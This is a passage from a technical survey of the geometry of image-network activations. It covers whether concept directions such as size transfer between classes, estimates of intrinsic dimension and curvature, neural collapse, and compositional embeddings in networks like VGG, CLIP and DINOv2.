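If a property has two values, the pattern is the difference between the mean activations for those values. If the property is graded, like size, the researcher can regress each coordinate of the activation on it, and the slopes form the pattern.

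Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters and patterns in image networks, using concepts they could add or remove. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of 25,331 skin photographs and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a set of 12,611. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. For each concept they made pairs of pictures with and without it, and the difference between their activations gave the true displacement for that picture.

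In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and for all three data sets, the pattern had a higher average cosine with the true displacements than the filter did, but the filter was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Because the cosines are averaged over pictures, they don't show whether the true displacement differs between classes. Concept vectors can also vary between samples and layers.

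Pahde and colleagues then briefly retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along each vector, to stop them relying on the timestamp or the brightness. When every test picture had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before correction, 30 to 37% after correction with one of four kinds of filter, and 69% with the pattern. When every X-ray was brighter, accuracy rose from 50% to between 55 and 70% with filters and to 75% with the pattern. But in another network, ResNet18, the pattern raised accuracy on the brightened X-rays to 67%, compared with 74% for the best filter, and using the pattern to correct for the timestamp lowered accuracy on unaltered skin photographs from 84 to 76%.

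### Adding the direction in another region

In the third test, the researcher adds the dogs' displacement to the activation of a small car, runs the remaining layers, and judges the result by the network's output. The probe's reading is not suitable for this because adding a·w to any activation raises the reading along w by a·‖w‖², even if the direction means nothing for cars.

If the pictures are rendered, the researcher can edit a small car's activation with the direction estimated on dogs, then compare the output with the output for the same car drawn larger. Two useful controls are a random vector of equal length and the displacement estimated on cars. If the displacement estimated on cars also fails, the failure of the direction from dogs is only weak evidence that the direction is local, because the output may hardly depend on a car's size.

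A success is evidence that the later layers respond to the edit as they do to a real increase in the car's size. It doesn't show that car activations move along this direction when the car grows, because part of the difference between the edit and real growth may not affect the later layers. The fourth test therefore measures the distance from the edited activation to the nearest real car activations, and compares it with the same distance for real car activations left out of the reference set. The comparison is needed because, in hundreds of dimensions, even real activations can lie far from their nearest neighbours.

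Closeness to real data is weak evidence on its own, because an edit of length zero also lands close to real data, and so does one that turns a small car into a small truck. A large distance doesn't prove that the output is wrong either, and all these distances depend on how one scales the axes. If the activation of the enlarged car is available, the distance from the edited activation to it is more informative. An edit that works should remove most of the original distance between the small car's activation and the large car's.

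### A "larger" direction from dogs, tested on cars

Suppose a researcher has 200 three-dimensional models of dogs and 200 of cars, and renders each at five sizes, filling 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the frame. Each model keeps the same viewpoint and background at every size. The researcher picks these at random for each model, using the same distribution for dogs and cars, and records the network's activations for every image at one layer.

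The researcher first trains a probe and estimates a displacement on 100 of the dogs, then checks both on the other 100. If they fail there, the direction isn't even a good local one. Next, the researcher applies the dog probe to the cars without retraining it and compares the results with those of a probe trained on half of the cars. For the cosines, the researcher splits the data by model rather than by picture, so that no dog appears in both halves. Estimating the displacement separately for each step in size also helps, because if the direction changes from small to large in the same way for both classes, a cosine between averages can't reveal the change. Finally, the researcher adds the dogs' displacement to small cars, first for one step and then for four, and compares the outputs and activations with those of the enlarged cars.

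| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The dog probe reads car size correctly, the corrected cosine is near 1, and edited cars match enlarged ones | The direction works for cars, both for reading size and for changing it |
| The slope is correct but all car readings are too high by the same amount | Cars share the readout but need their own threshold |
| The corrected cosine is near 1 and the slope is correct, but car readings scatter widely | Size moves both classes the same way, but other features of cars disturb the dog probe |
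| The dog probe works on cars, but the corrected cosine is low and edited cars miss their targets | The classes share a readout but not a displacement |
| The dog probe and the dogs' displacement fail on cars, while those estimated on cars work | The dogs' direction is local |
| Editing works for one step in size but not for four | The direction turns as size grows, or the network encodes size on another scale |
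| A probe trained on cars also fails | This layer may not encode car size linearly, so the failure of the dog probe isn't evidence of a turn |

If the dogs' direction is local, the researcher can still train one probe on both classes, with a separate offset for each, and test it on new models. Success would mean that dogs and cars have a common readout that training on dogs alone didn't find. Even the best result in the table covers only two classes. To support a claim about all the classes in a data set, the researcher has to leave each one out of training in turn, test on it, and report the worst result along with the average.

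## Do image activations form a curved manifold, with different classes in different regions?

The tests above compare a few classes at a time. Researchers have also studied the shape of the whole region that image activations occupy, usually by counting its dimensions in two ways and comparing the results.

### Counting dimensions in two ways

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The number of components needed to account for most of the variance is a linear measure of dimension. A flat sheet of paper needs two components, at any angle. A rolled-up sheet needs three, although its intrinsic dimension is still two, because an ant on it has only two independent ways to move. If the number of components greatly exceeds the intrinsic dimension,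 the manifold may be curved.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d, so with more dimensions the second neighbour tends to be barely farther away than the first. The probability that the ratio μ of the two distances exceeds x is x^(−d). Half of all ratios thus exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100. With N points, the estimate is

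d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

Curvature hardly affects this estimate as long as neighbouring points lie close together.

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied both measures to convolutional networks, the main kind of image network before the Vision Transformer. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, PCA needed about 200 components to explain 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18. TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions, so they also ran it on artificial points from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. The estimate for those points was about 100 times as high and kept rising as they added more points, so underestimation alone doesn't explain the low value for real activations.

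Ansuini and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension layer by layer in 14 networks, using about 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 about a fifth to two fifths of the way through the network, then fell. Across all of ImageNet's categories, the estimate for the last hidden layer was about 12 in ResNet152 and 25 in AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates classified new photographs more accurately (a correlation of 0.94). In VGG-16, the number of principal components changed across the layers in much the same way whether or not the network had been trained. They concluded that image classifiers reduce the dimension of their manifolds without necessarily flattening them.

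*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (Kaufman and Azencot, 2023) measures curvature directly. In trained convolutional networks, curvature rises steeply in the early layers, stays level for a long stretch, and rises again near the end. In untrained networks, it flattens out instead. The paper also finds that intrinsic dimension doesn't necessarily indicate curvature, so a fall in one doesn't imply a fall in the other.

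In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on the attention heads of Vision Transformers. Heads are units that run in parallel within each attention step, and their outputs are added together. The researchers ran 80,000 ImageNet photographs through large versions of five models, including CLIP and DINOv2. In early layers, the number of components PCA needed for 99% of the variance was close to the TwoNN estimate. The TwoNN estimate then rose and fell, as in convolutional networks, while the number of components kept growing. The first component's share of the variance dropped from around 50% to around 10%. Basile and colleagues took the growing gap as a sign that heads close to the output lie on more curved manifolds.

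The number of components doesn't always grow with depth. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers. This doesn't contradict the result for heads, because the paper measured whole-layer activations on time series rather than single heads on photographs. But it does show that how the number changes with depth depends on what one measures.

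### Do these estimates measure dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the estimated rise in intrinsic dimension in early layers is mathematically impossible. Most network layers are Lipschitz, which means that a layer can increase the distance between two activations by at most a fixed factor. Such a layer can't turn a curve into a surface, so the true intrinsic dimension can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but never rise. Since the estimates do rise, they can't even be a constant fraction of the true value.

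An experiment in the 2019 study shows how this can happen. Ansuini and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and brightened every pixel in an image by the same random amount, which varied widely between images. The TwoNN estimate fell from about 13 to about 3, even though adding a new way for the images to vary can't lower the true dimension. It fell because the differences in brightness were large enough to dominate the distances between neighbours. The estimate therefore depends on which kinds of variation are large at the scale of those distances, and a layer can change that without adding or removing any dimension.

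Schulte and Rügamer propose that the dimension estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. They measured this spread with an entropy, which is high if many principal components have similar variances and low if a few dominate. The entropy closely tracked the estimated dimension as both rose and fell with depth, in convolutional networks and in Vision Transformers, including two sizes of DINOv3.

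This criticism undermines comparisons between layers more than it does the gap between the two measures within one layer. The artificial cloud gave a very different estimate, so the activations in VGG-16 clearly don't form a single flat, normally distributed cloud. But their true dimension may be well above 18, and the size of the gap is weak evidence of how strongly the manifold curves.

### Curved surfaces or separate flat pieces?

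The two measures can also differ without any curvature. Suppose the activations for each of 100 classes form a flat two-dimensional patch, and each patch extends along its own two directions. TwoNN would give a value near 2, because each activation's nearest neighbours belong to the same class. PCA might need 200 components for the variation within classes and 99 more for the differences between class averages.

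This matters for the result on attention heads because the 80,000 photographs came from all of ImageNet's classes. If later layers move the classes apart, the number of components can grow even if each class stays flat. Analysing one class at a time, as Ansuini and colleagues did when they tracked intrinsic dimension, reduces the problem, but a class such as "dog" may itself consist of separate clusters. A size direction found on dogs can fail as badly across flat patches with different orientations as on a curved surface, because size may move the activations differently in each patch.

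Brown and colleagues found disconnected pieces in image data sets, and these seem to correspond to classes, according to Schulte and Rügamer's summary of the work. The classes may not be separate in activation space, though, because a continuous function can bring separate regions together. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of ResNet-34 activations separately for seven ImageNet classes, but these estimates all rose with depth too, so they can't be the true dimensions of the class manifolds either.

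A class manifold is the set of activations that all images of one class produce. Its radius measures how far the activations spread from their average, and its dimension measures how many directions they spread in. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed a theory of how radius and dimension affect how well a linear classifier can separate classes, and Cohen and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2020.

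A linear classifier with 768 weights can typically separate about twice that many points, or 1,536, into two randomly chosen groups. Now suppose that each of P classes extends without limit along D directions of its own. The classifier's weights must be at right angles to all of them, or some members of a class would end up on the wrong side of the boundary. That leaves 768 − P·D dimensions for separating the classes, so

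P ≈ 2·(768 − P·D), which gives P ≈ 1,536 / (1 + 2D).

With D = 10, the classifier can separate only about 73 classes. But if all classes extend along the same ten directions, it loses only ten dimensions and can separate about 2·(768 − 10) = 1,516. Real classes have a limited radius, so the difference is smaller in practice. Still, training a classifier might favour a shared size direction, because a network can separate more classes if changes that don't affect the label move every class the same way.

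### Are different kinds of object far apart?

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse in classifiers that keep training long after they have learned to label their training images correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages become equally spaced. The average for dogs ends up as far from the average for cats as from the average for cars.

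The angle between the averages follows from the symmetry. Let m₁, …, m_K be the averages of K classes, measured from their common centre and scaled to length 1. They add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is therefore

K + K(K − 1)·c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1).

With 1,000 classes, c is about −0.001, so any two averages are almost exactly at right angles. The spaniel average is then as far from the terrier average as from the lorry average. Complete collapse would also remove information about a dog's size from this layer, because every photograph of a spaniel would produce the same activation. If the collapse is nearly complete, the displacement for size is very short, so estimates of its direction are sensitive to noise. A size direction may be easier to find in an earlier layer.

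Neural collapse is a limiting case for classifiers trained with labels. There is no similar reason to expect classes to be equally spaced in DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, or in the middle layers of a classifier. Related classes may well lie closer together there. A fair test has to compare the distances between class averages with the spread within each class, because in high-dimensional spaces the distances to a point's nearest and farthest neighbours tend to become similar. Even a large distance between dogs and cars wouldn't show that their size directions differ.

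Two-dimensional maps can make classes look closer or farther apart than they are. UMAP arranges points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close. But no more than three points in a plane can be equally far apart, and 1,000 equally spaced class averages require 999 dimensions. A map of a collapsed layer therefore has to place some classes nearer to each other than others, even though their averages are equally spaced in the original space. The gaps between clusters on a UMAP map, and the sizes of the clusters, are weak evidence about the original space. A two-component PCA map keeps straight lines straight, but it can place two distant points on top of each other if they differ only in the components it leaves out.

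### Curve orientation and colour

Curvature is easier to study for a single property than for a whole class. GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), the network with the floppy-ear neurons, contains neurons called curve detectors, each of which responds most strongly to a curved edge at a particular orientation. Gorton (2024) studied these detectors, and Goodfire includes that work in a long list of evidence for curved structure in neural networks.

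A simplified model shows how such neurons produce a curved manifold. Suppose there are 36 curve detectors with preferred orientations 10° apart. Each detector's response to an edge follows a bell curve centered on its preferred orientation, with a standard deviation of 15°. Rotating the edge through 360° moves the activation around a closed loop. The loop is intrinsically one-dimensional, but PCA needs nine components to account for 90% of its variance because each orientation activates a different small group of neurons.

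The displacement direction also changes quickly along this loop. For two orientations that differ by an angle Δ, the cosine between the displacement directions is approximately

(1 − Δ²/2σ²)·exp(−Δ²/4σ²).

This cosine is 0.70 when the orientations differ by 10° and zero when they differ by about 21°. On the simple circle from earlier, the directions are at right angles only after 90°. A direction estimated from edges near one orientation therefore fails after a much smaller change in orientation here, and narrower responses would make that change smaller still. The loop's intrinsic dimension is one in both cases, so measuring it wouldn't reveal this difference.

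Goodfire cites three studies for the claim that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. In an idealised version, an activation has the coordinates (s·cos h, s·sin h, l), where h is the hue as an angle, s the saturation and l the lightness. Making a colour lighter always adds to the third coordinate, so lightness has a global direction. Making a colour more saturated moves the activation away from the grey axis, along (cos h, sin h, 0), which depends on the hue. This direction reverses between opposite hues such as red and cyan, so a "more saturated" direction estimated from red objects would make cyan objects greyer. Changing the hue moves the activation around the axis, by a distance that shrinks to zero as the colour approaches grey. Even in this simple shape, finding a global direction for lightness doesn't show that saturation or hue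 has one.

### Concepts as regions in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed recent study of an image network's geometry, *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They started from the linear picture and trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's activations. This is a network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each activation had 768 numbers, and the autoencoder used eight directions at a time from a dictionary of 32,000. It accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

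Many directions corresponded to recognisable concepts. The directions most useful for outlining objects responded along object boundaries. Those most useful for estimating depth fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. One of the most useful directions for recognising a rabbit was active everywhere in the picture except on the rabbit. It became inactive when the researchers masked the rabbit, so it wasn't just detecting the background.

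DINOv2's dictionary differed from the geometry that Fel and colleagues take the linear representation hypothesis to imply, a large set of nearly perpendicular directions with few active at once. For comparison, they computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in which all cosines were below 0.066. The dictionary contained small groups of much more similar directions, and a few directions accounted for a disproportionate share of its variation. Some directions were active almost everywhere because they encoded position in the picture. Others came in opposite pairs, such as left and right or black and white.

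These departures don't rule out global directions. Two concepts can have similar directions even if each concept's direction is the same for every input, and an opposite pair may be the two ends of one axis. The training method may also contribute to the similarity. It required each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so the directions could contain any component the activations share.

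Within single photographs, patch activations changed smoothly across the picture and seemed to lie between a few extreme points. In the last layers, the information about each patch's position had shrunk to a roughly two-dimensional sheet. Removing that information left the pattern largely intact, so position didn't explain it.

This led Fel and colleagues to propose, as a working hypothesis, that concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each region consists of all the weighted averages of a set of landmark points, which they call archetypes, with non-negative weights that add up to one. One group of archetypes might represent animals, another colours and a third textures. The activation for a patch showing a fluffy brown rabbit would then be the sum of a point near "rabbit" in the first region, a point near "brown"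 in the second and a point near "fluffy" in the third. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum, so they call their proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

Attention makes this structure plausible. Each head computes weighted averages of a set of vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one, and the network adds the outputs of all heads. The output of an attention step therefore has this structure even in an untrained network. The vectors being averaged also change with the input, so this isn't evidence that the regions correspond to lasting concepts such as "rabbit".

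Fel and colleagues report three observations in favour of the hypothesis:

- Straight lines between patch activations left the area near real data, while paths made of short steps between neighbouring activations stayed close to it.
- About ten archetypes per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder.
- Concepts tended to be active together in groups, as they would if each group of archetypes formed its own region.

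The first observation fits the hypothesis only if the activations occupy part of the sum, for example because each patch uses only a few of the regions, which the hypothesis also assumes. A sum of convex regions is itself convex, so if the activations filled it, straight lines between them would stay inside. Steps between real neighbours stay near the data on almost any shape, so that result adds little support. In the second comparison, the archetypes could be chosen to suit each image, whereas the autoencoder's dictionary had to serve all of them. Fel and colleagues also prove that many different sets of regions can produce the same sum, so we generally can't identify the individual regions from the final activations alone.

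If the hypothesis is correct, some directions could be global and others local. Suppose size has its own region with archetypes a_small and a_large. Moving from small to large then adds a_large − a_small, whatever the other regions contribute, so the displacement is the same for dogs and cars. But suppose instead that dogs and cars have separate small and large archetypes within a single region of objects. The displacement is then the difference between two dog archetypes for dogs and between two car archetypes for cars, and these two displacements need not be parallel.

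### Evidence for flatter geometry

Some theories in neuroscience hold that the visual system gradually untangles and flattens the manifolds of different objects. Ansuini and colleagues note that their results differ from those of an earlier study, which found such unfolding in a small network on simple data sets. Kaufman and Azencot found flatter activations in networks trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and their labels.

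With videos, one can test for flatness without measuring the whole manifold. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations for three successive frames, the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂ is 0° when the activations move in a straight line. If this angle is smaller in a trained network than in pixel space, the network has straightened the video's path.

Noise affects this test too. If the three frames differ only by independent noise, x₂ enters the two displacements with opposite signs, so their expected cosine is about −0.5, an angle of about 120°. A network can therefore reduce the angle by filtering out noise, without straightening the object's path.

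Even if the straightening is real, it is compatible with the curvature measurements above. A video of a dog walking towards the camera follows one path across the manifold, and that path can be straight while the manifold curves in other directions, just as a vertical thread in a hanging curtain can be straight while the curtain folds. A straight path for each video would be evidence that the size direction doesn't turn as the dog gets larger in the frame. It wouldn't show that the paths of dogs and cars are parallel, because testing that requires comparing displacements between videos.

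*Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) splits image embeddings, the activations that a network outputs for whole images, into vectors for separate concepts, which can be added together to recognise new pairs of concepts. With DINO embeddings, this worked better in ordinary flat space than after rescaling every embedding to the same length, which places them all on a sphere. Most unseen pairs went unrecognised in both cases, but accuracy on one data set was about 9.4% in flat space and 4.8% on the sphere, and on another it was 2.8% and 0.7%. The comparison favours flat space over this particular curved shape, though rescaling also discards any information in an embedding's length.

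## Does changing one property move the activation the same way for every class?

To test whether a car's activation moves like a dog's when both get larger, researchers change one property of a picture, keep the rest fixed or at least known, and compare the activations. They need this comparison because even a complete map of the manifold wouldn't show whether the two move alike. Changes to the whole picture are the easiest to make, because a computer can flip, rotate or rescale any photograph.

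### One map for every photograph

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested whether such a change has a predictable effect. Let φ(x) be the activation for picture x, and g a change such as a vertical flip. They looked for a matrix A and a vector b such that

φ(gx) ≈ A·φ(x) + b.

Some map from the old activations to the new ones nearly always exists, because if φ(x) retains all the information in the picture, one can reconstruct the picture from it, flip the picture and run the network again. The experiment tests whether a much simpler map, with one matrix A and one vector b, works for every picture.

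They began with HOG, an older method that describes a picture by counting edge orientations in small cells. They fitted the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. Fitting all of the roughly one million coefficients freely gave poor predictions, but the predictions were much better when each output number could depend on only five input numbers. With these maps, a classifier for cat and dog faces worked almost as well on rotated and rescaled pictures as on the originals.

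Lenc and Vedaldi then turned to AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers. They changed a photograph, ran the network up to one of these layers, applied a learned map to undo the change there, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet misclassifies 43% of unchanged photographs. For changed photographs, the percentages were:

| Where the map acts | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling by 0.71 | 90° rotation |
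|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| Layer 2 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| Layer 3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Layer 4 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Layer 5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

Horizontal flips hardly affect AlexNet. For vertical flips and rotations, a map in the first layer removes nearly all the additional error, while a map in the fifth leaves 8 to 10 percentage points of it. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers hold more specialised information, so a perfect map may not exist for changes absent from the training data. In their figures, a map reduces the error on rescaled pictures from 61% to 50% or less, which contradicts their statement that it does no better than leaving the features unchanged.

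These percentages are averages over ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so they don't show whether one map worked for all of them. The 8 points that vertical flips added to the error in layer 5 could come from a slight increase in every category. They could also come from the error rising from 43% to 100% in about 14% of the categories and staying the same in the rest. The percentages also depend only on AlexNet's output. From layer 3 onwards, maps trained to preserve the classification gave fewer errors than maps trained to predict the activation, but they predicted the activation less accurately.

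In one experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi learned rotation maps from pictures without cats, then used them to estimate the angle of cats' heads in randomly rotated photographs. Guessing the same angle every time gave an average error of 87°. With layer 3 activations, the error was 15.0° using the maps, compared with 13.2° when they rotated the picture and ran the network again. With layer 5 activations, it was 17.4° using the maps and 12.9° using the rotated picture. The maps therefore transferred to cats, though less well in the deeper layer. The model that turned activations into angles had been trained on 300 cats, so this is evidence that the maps transfer to a new category, not that the whole procedure does.

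### Why a shared matrix is weaker than a shared direction

Moving every activation along the same direction v is the special case in which A leaves every activation unchanged and b = δ·v. A general matrix A can move different activations in different directions, as the quarter turn did earlier.

Suppose a layer has four positions in a row, with one number at each, and an object produces a 1 at each position it covers. A horizontal flip reverses the row. An object at the left end goes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), a displacement of (−1, 0, 0, 1). An object at the right end has the opposite displacement, and an object that covers both middle positions doesn't move at all. One matrix describes all three cases, but no single direction does. In any network, flipping twice restores the original picture, so the displacement for a mirror image is always the reverse of the displacement for the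 original.

The maps for AlexNet include such a rearrangement of positions. Lenc and Vedaldi also found that 252 of the 256 channels in layer 5 were approximately invariant to rescaling. A channel is one feature that the network computes at every position, and "invariant" here means that the map can move a channel's values to their new positions without mixing in other channels. The activation as a whole still changes, by an amount that depends on where the object was.

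A matrix can also give each class its own direction. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation is 1 for dogs and 0 for cars, and another is 0 for dogs and 1 for cars. A matrix can add v_dog times the first coordinate and v_car times the second, which predicts growth perfectly for both classes even if v_dog and v_car are at right angles. But a matrix fitted only on dogs and cars doesn't specify how boats move. It therefore helps to fit b alone as well, with A fixed, and compare how well each version predicts a class left out of the fitting.

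The same caution applies to the matrix that Erdogan and Lucic fitted to 90° turns. Each of their computer-generated pictures contained four shapes, one in each quarter, chosen from eight kinds. They trained two autoencoders on these pictures and recorded the 256 numbers in the middle layer. If z is the activation before any turn, a single matrix M was used to predict the activation as Mz after one turn, M²z after two and M³z after three. On average, it explained 98.7% of the variance. Predicting no change explained 5% in the convolutional autoencoder and 49% in the other.

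This is a close fit, but a 90° turn only moves each pixel's value to a new place, so it is already multiplication by a matrix in pixel space. If an autoencoder compresses these pictures almost linearly, such a matrix would also exist for its activations. An autoencoder also has to retain each shape's orientation to reconstruct the picture, whereas a classifier may discard it. Erdogan and Lucic leave open whether the method works as well in large models. For their small models, they built a sparse autoencoder that describes all four orientations of a picture with the same dictionary entries and then uses M to restore the orientation. Probes trained on its reconstructions mostly did better than probes trained on those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, but it needed a less sparse description to reconstruct the activations equally well.

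Rotating a photograph also differs from changing the pose of an object in it, because rotation turns the background too and shows no new part of the object. When a real car turns, the background stays still and a side of the car appears that the first photograph didn't show.

### Captions as sums of an object and an attribute

Other researchers vary an attribute such as "wet" or "rusty" and test whether the activation is the sum of one vector for the object and one for the attribute. If it is, the step from dry to wet is the same for dogs and cars. Most of this work uses CLIP, an image network and a text network trained together to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings.

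*Linear Spaces of Meanings* proves that simple averages give the closest such sum. The vector for "wet" is the average embedding of everything wet minus the overall average, and the vector for "dog" is found in the same way. The prediction for "wet dog" is the overall average plus both vectors. With two objects and two attributes, the error of each prediction is exactly a quarter of the difference between the two displacements. For dogs and cars, with d_dog as the step from dry dog to wet dog and d_car as the same step for cars, the error for "wet dog" is

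(d_dog − d_car)/4.

The quality of the approximation thus directly measures how differently the attribute moves the two objects.

The main experiments applied this to CLIP's captions, using two collections of labelled photographs. MIT-States has 245 objects and 115 adjectives, which make 28,175 pairs. UT-Zappos has 12 types of shoe and 16 finer descriptions, mostly materials. CLIP can label a photograph by comparing its embedding with the embedding of each possible caption. On MIT-States, this method chose the right pair for 7.7% of photographs. Replacing the caption embeddings with sums raised accuracy to 11.5%, even though all the sums were built from 360 vectors. On UT-Zappos, the sums lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%.

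Some of this regularity comes from the wording. "Red car" and "red house" share a word, and even an untrained text network arranged such captions roughly as a sum would. For "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words, the arrangement appeared only after training. Sums fitted less well when the captions included idioms such as "big apple" and "cold shoulder". Using sums to guide an image generator worked for simple settings such as a beach or a street, but not for "underwater" or "in a volcano".

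Averaging the captions also produced a readout that worked on more kinds of picture. In the Waterbirds collection, CLIP is used to distinguish land birds from water birds, and some birds appear against a background typical of the other kind. With ordinary captions, its accuracy was 84.4% overall but only 45.3% for the worst combination of bird and background. Averaging each bird's caption over several backgrounds raised overall accuracy to 88.0% and raised accuracy for the worst combination much more, to 64.6%, though a large gap remained.

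In a further experiment, the researchers averaged the image embeddings of five photographs of one item, such as a particular shirt, and subtracted the average for shirts in general. They added this displacement to the embedding of a caption such as "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch" and searched for the matching photograph. The search scored 37.0, where 100 means that the right photograph always comes first and 50 that it always comes second. A method that trains a new word for each item scored 28.4. The same displacement was therefore useful in captions describing different settings, although every item was a piece of clothing.

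### Sums of image embeddings on a sphere

Photographs are harder to decompose than captions, because two photographs of a wet dog differ in many other ways, and many pairs of property and object have no photographs at all. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for photographs that also accounts for curvature, since CLIP's embeddings usually have length 1 and so lie on a sphere.

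The method first finds the centre μ of the embeddings on the sphere. It then represents each embedding u by an arrow in the flat space that touches the sphere at μ. The arrow points along the geodesic from μ to u, and its length is the angle between them. In this flat space, averages give one arrow for each object and one for each attribute, with more weight on the photographs that CLIP matches most closely to the label. To predict an unseen pair, the method adds the two arrows and maps their sum v back to the sphere:

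u = cos(‖v‖)·μ + sin(‖v‖)·v/‖v‖.

An attribute has the same arrow for every object here, but it can move their embeddings differently on the sphere. Photographs in MIT-States lie about 45° from the centre on average, according to *Not Only Text*'s supplement. At that distance, if the arrows for the object and the attribute are at right angles, a small change in the attribute moves the embedding in the same direction as it would at the centre, but 10% less far. If the arrows are parallel, the direction turns by 45°. The sphere's curvature therefore matters most for attributes that are confounded with the object.

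On UT-Zappos, the sums recognised 55.9% of photographs of unseen pairs, compared with 45.7% for CLIP's ordinary captions, but on MIT-States they recognised 36.1%, compared with 45.3%. These figures are higher than the earlier ones partly because the test allows fewer candidate pairs. A plausible reason the collections differ is that suede changes the look of one shoe much as it changes another, while "burnt" can look quite different on a pizza and on a piece of wood.

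Berasi and colleagues report that their method also beat a version that adds the embeddings but ignores curvature. They repeated the comparison on MERU, a model whose embeddings lie on a hyperbolic surface, which bends like a saddle. On UT-Zappos, accuracy on unseen pairs was 40.3% with the curved method and 21.8% with the flat one. On MIT-States, it was 25.3% and 19.1%. It makes sense that accounting for the surface helps when a model is trained to compare embeddings on that surface.

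Pictures generated from the sums show some of the errors. The arrow for "boat" also contained water, which interfered with putting a boat in a desert. The arrow for "inflated" somewhat suggested round objects. "Tiger" plus "horse" produced something close to a zebra, and "dog" plus "forest" produced something close to a bear. Each arrow is a difference of means, so it includes whatever usually accompanies the object or attribute in the photographs.

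### Two objects in one scene

Sums also approximate the embeddings of scenes with several objects fairly well. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) approximated CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene by adding one vector for each object. On computer-rendered scenes, these sums explained 75 to 84% of the variance in the image embeddings. To the extent that the sums are accurate, replacing a red cube with a blue one shifts the embedding by the same amount and in the same direction, whatever the other object is. Replacing a red sphere with a blue one could still cause a different shift, because each object has its own vector.

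In fact, the two displacements can't be exactly equal if the embedding records which colour belongs to which object. Suppose that every scene's embedding is a sum of separate vectors for its colours and shapes. A red cube beside a blue sphere then gives

u_red + u_cube + u_blue + u_sphere,

and a blue cube beside a red sphere gives the same total. To distinguish the two scenes, the network has to let the effect of a colour depend at least slightly on the object that has it. A perfectly global colour direction would erase this information.

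CLIP's image embeddings do contain such information, according to work that *How can embedding models bind concepts?* cites, but comparing whole embeddings may not reveal it. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) tested whether distances between embeddings show which attributes belong together, in a task where guessing scores 25%. CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE scored near or below that level. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which are trained to reduce redundancy among their features, reached about 44%. Looking only at close neighbours didn't improve any network's score. The departures from a simple sum may thus be too small, or point in too many directions, to affect distances much.

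### Combinations missing from training

Whether a network develops shared displacements may depend on its training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a convolutional network to recognise two properties of each picture, such as shape and colour, but showed it only some of the combinations. The pictures were coloured digits, simple shapes and rendered scenes.

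The network was trained on six of the nine combinations of two properties with three values each, and it was nearly perfect on those six. On the other three, accuracy fell by about 78% for recognising coloured digits, 17% for the colour of objects in one set of rendered scenes, and only 3% for the orientation of shapes in another set. More of the same data hardly helped. When the network saw only three of the nine combinations, accuracy on the rest fell by 60 to 80%, even with four times as many pictures.

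Seeing more combinations did help, and it also changed the geometry:

- When training covered fewer than 10% of the combinations, even a probe fitted on all combinations read the properties with less than 80% accuracy.
- Between 25 and 75%, such a probe became perfect, but the network itself recognised only 60 to 80% of unseen combinations.
- Above 75%, sums of one vector per property value explained more than 80% of the variance, and the vectors for different properties were nearly at right angles. On most of the data sets, accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90%.

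In the middle range, an ordinary probe would not have revealed the problem. Uselis and colleagues chose the version of each network that scored best on the test combinations, so these accuracies are optimistic, which makes the failures more convincing.

An exact sum would make unseen combinations easy, because any three corners of a parallelogram determine the fourth:

large car = small car + (large dog − small dog).

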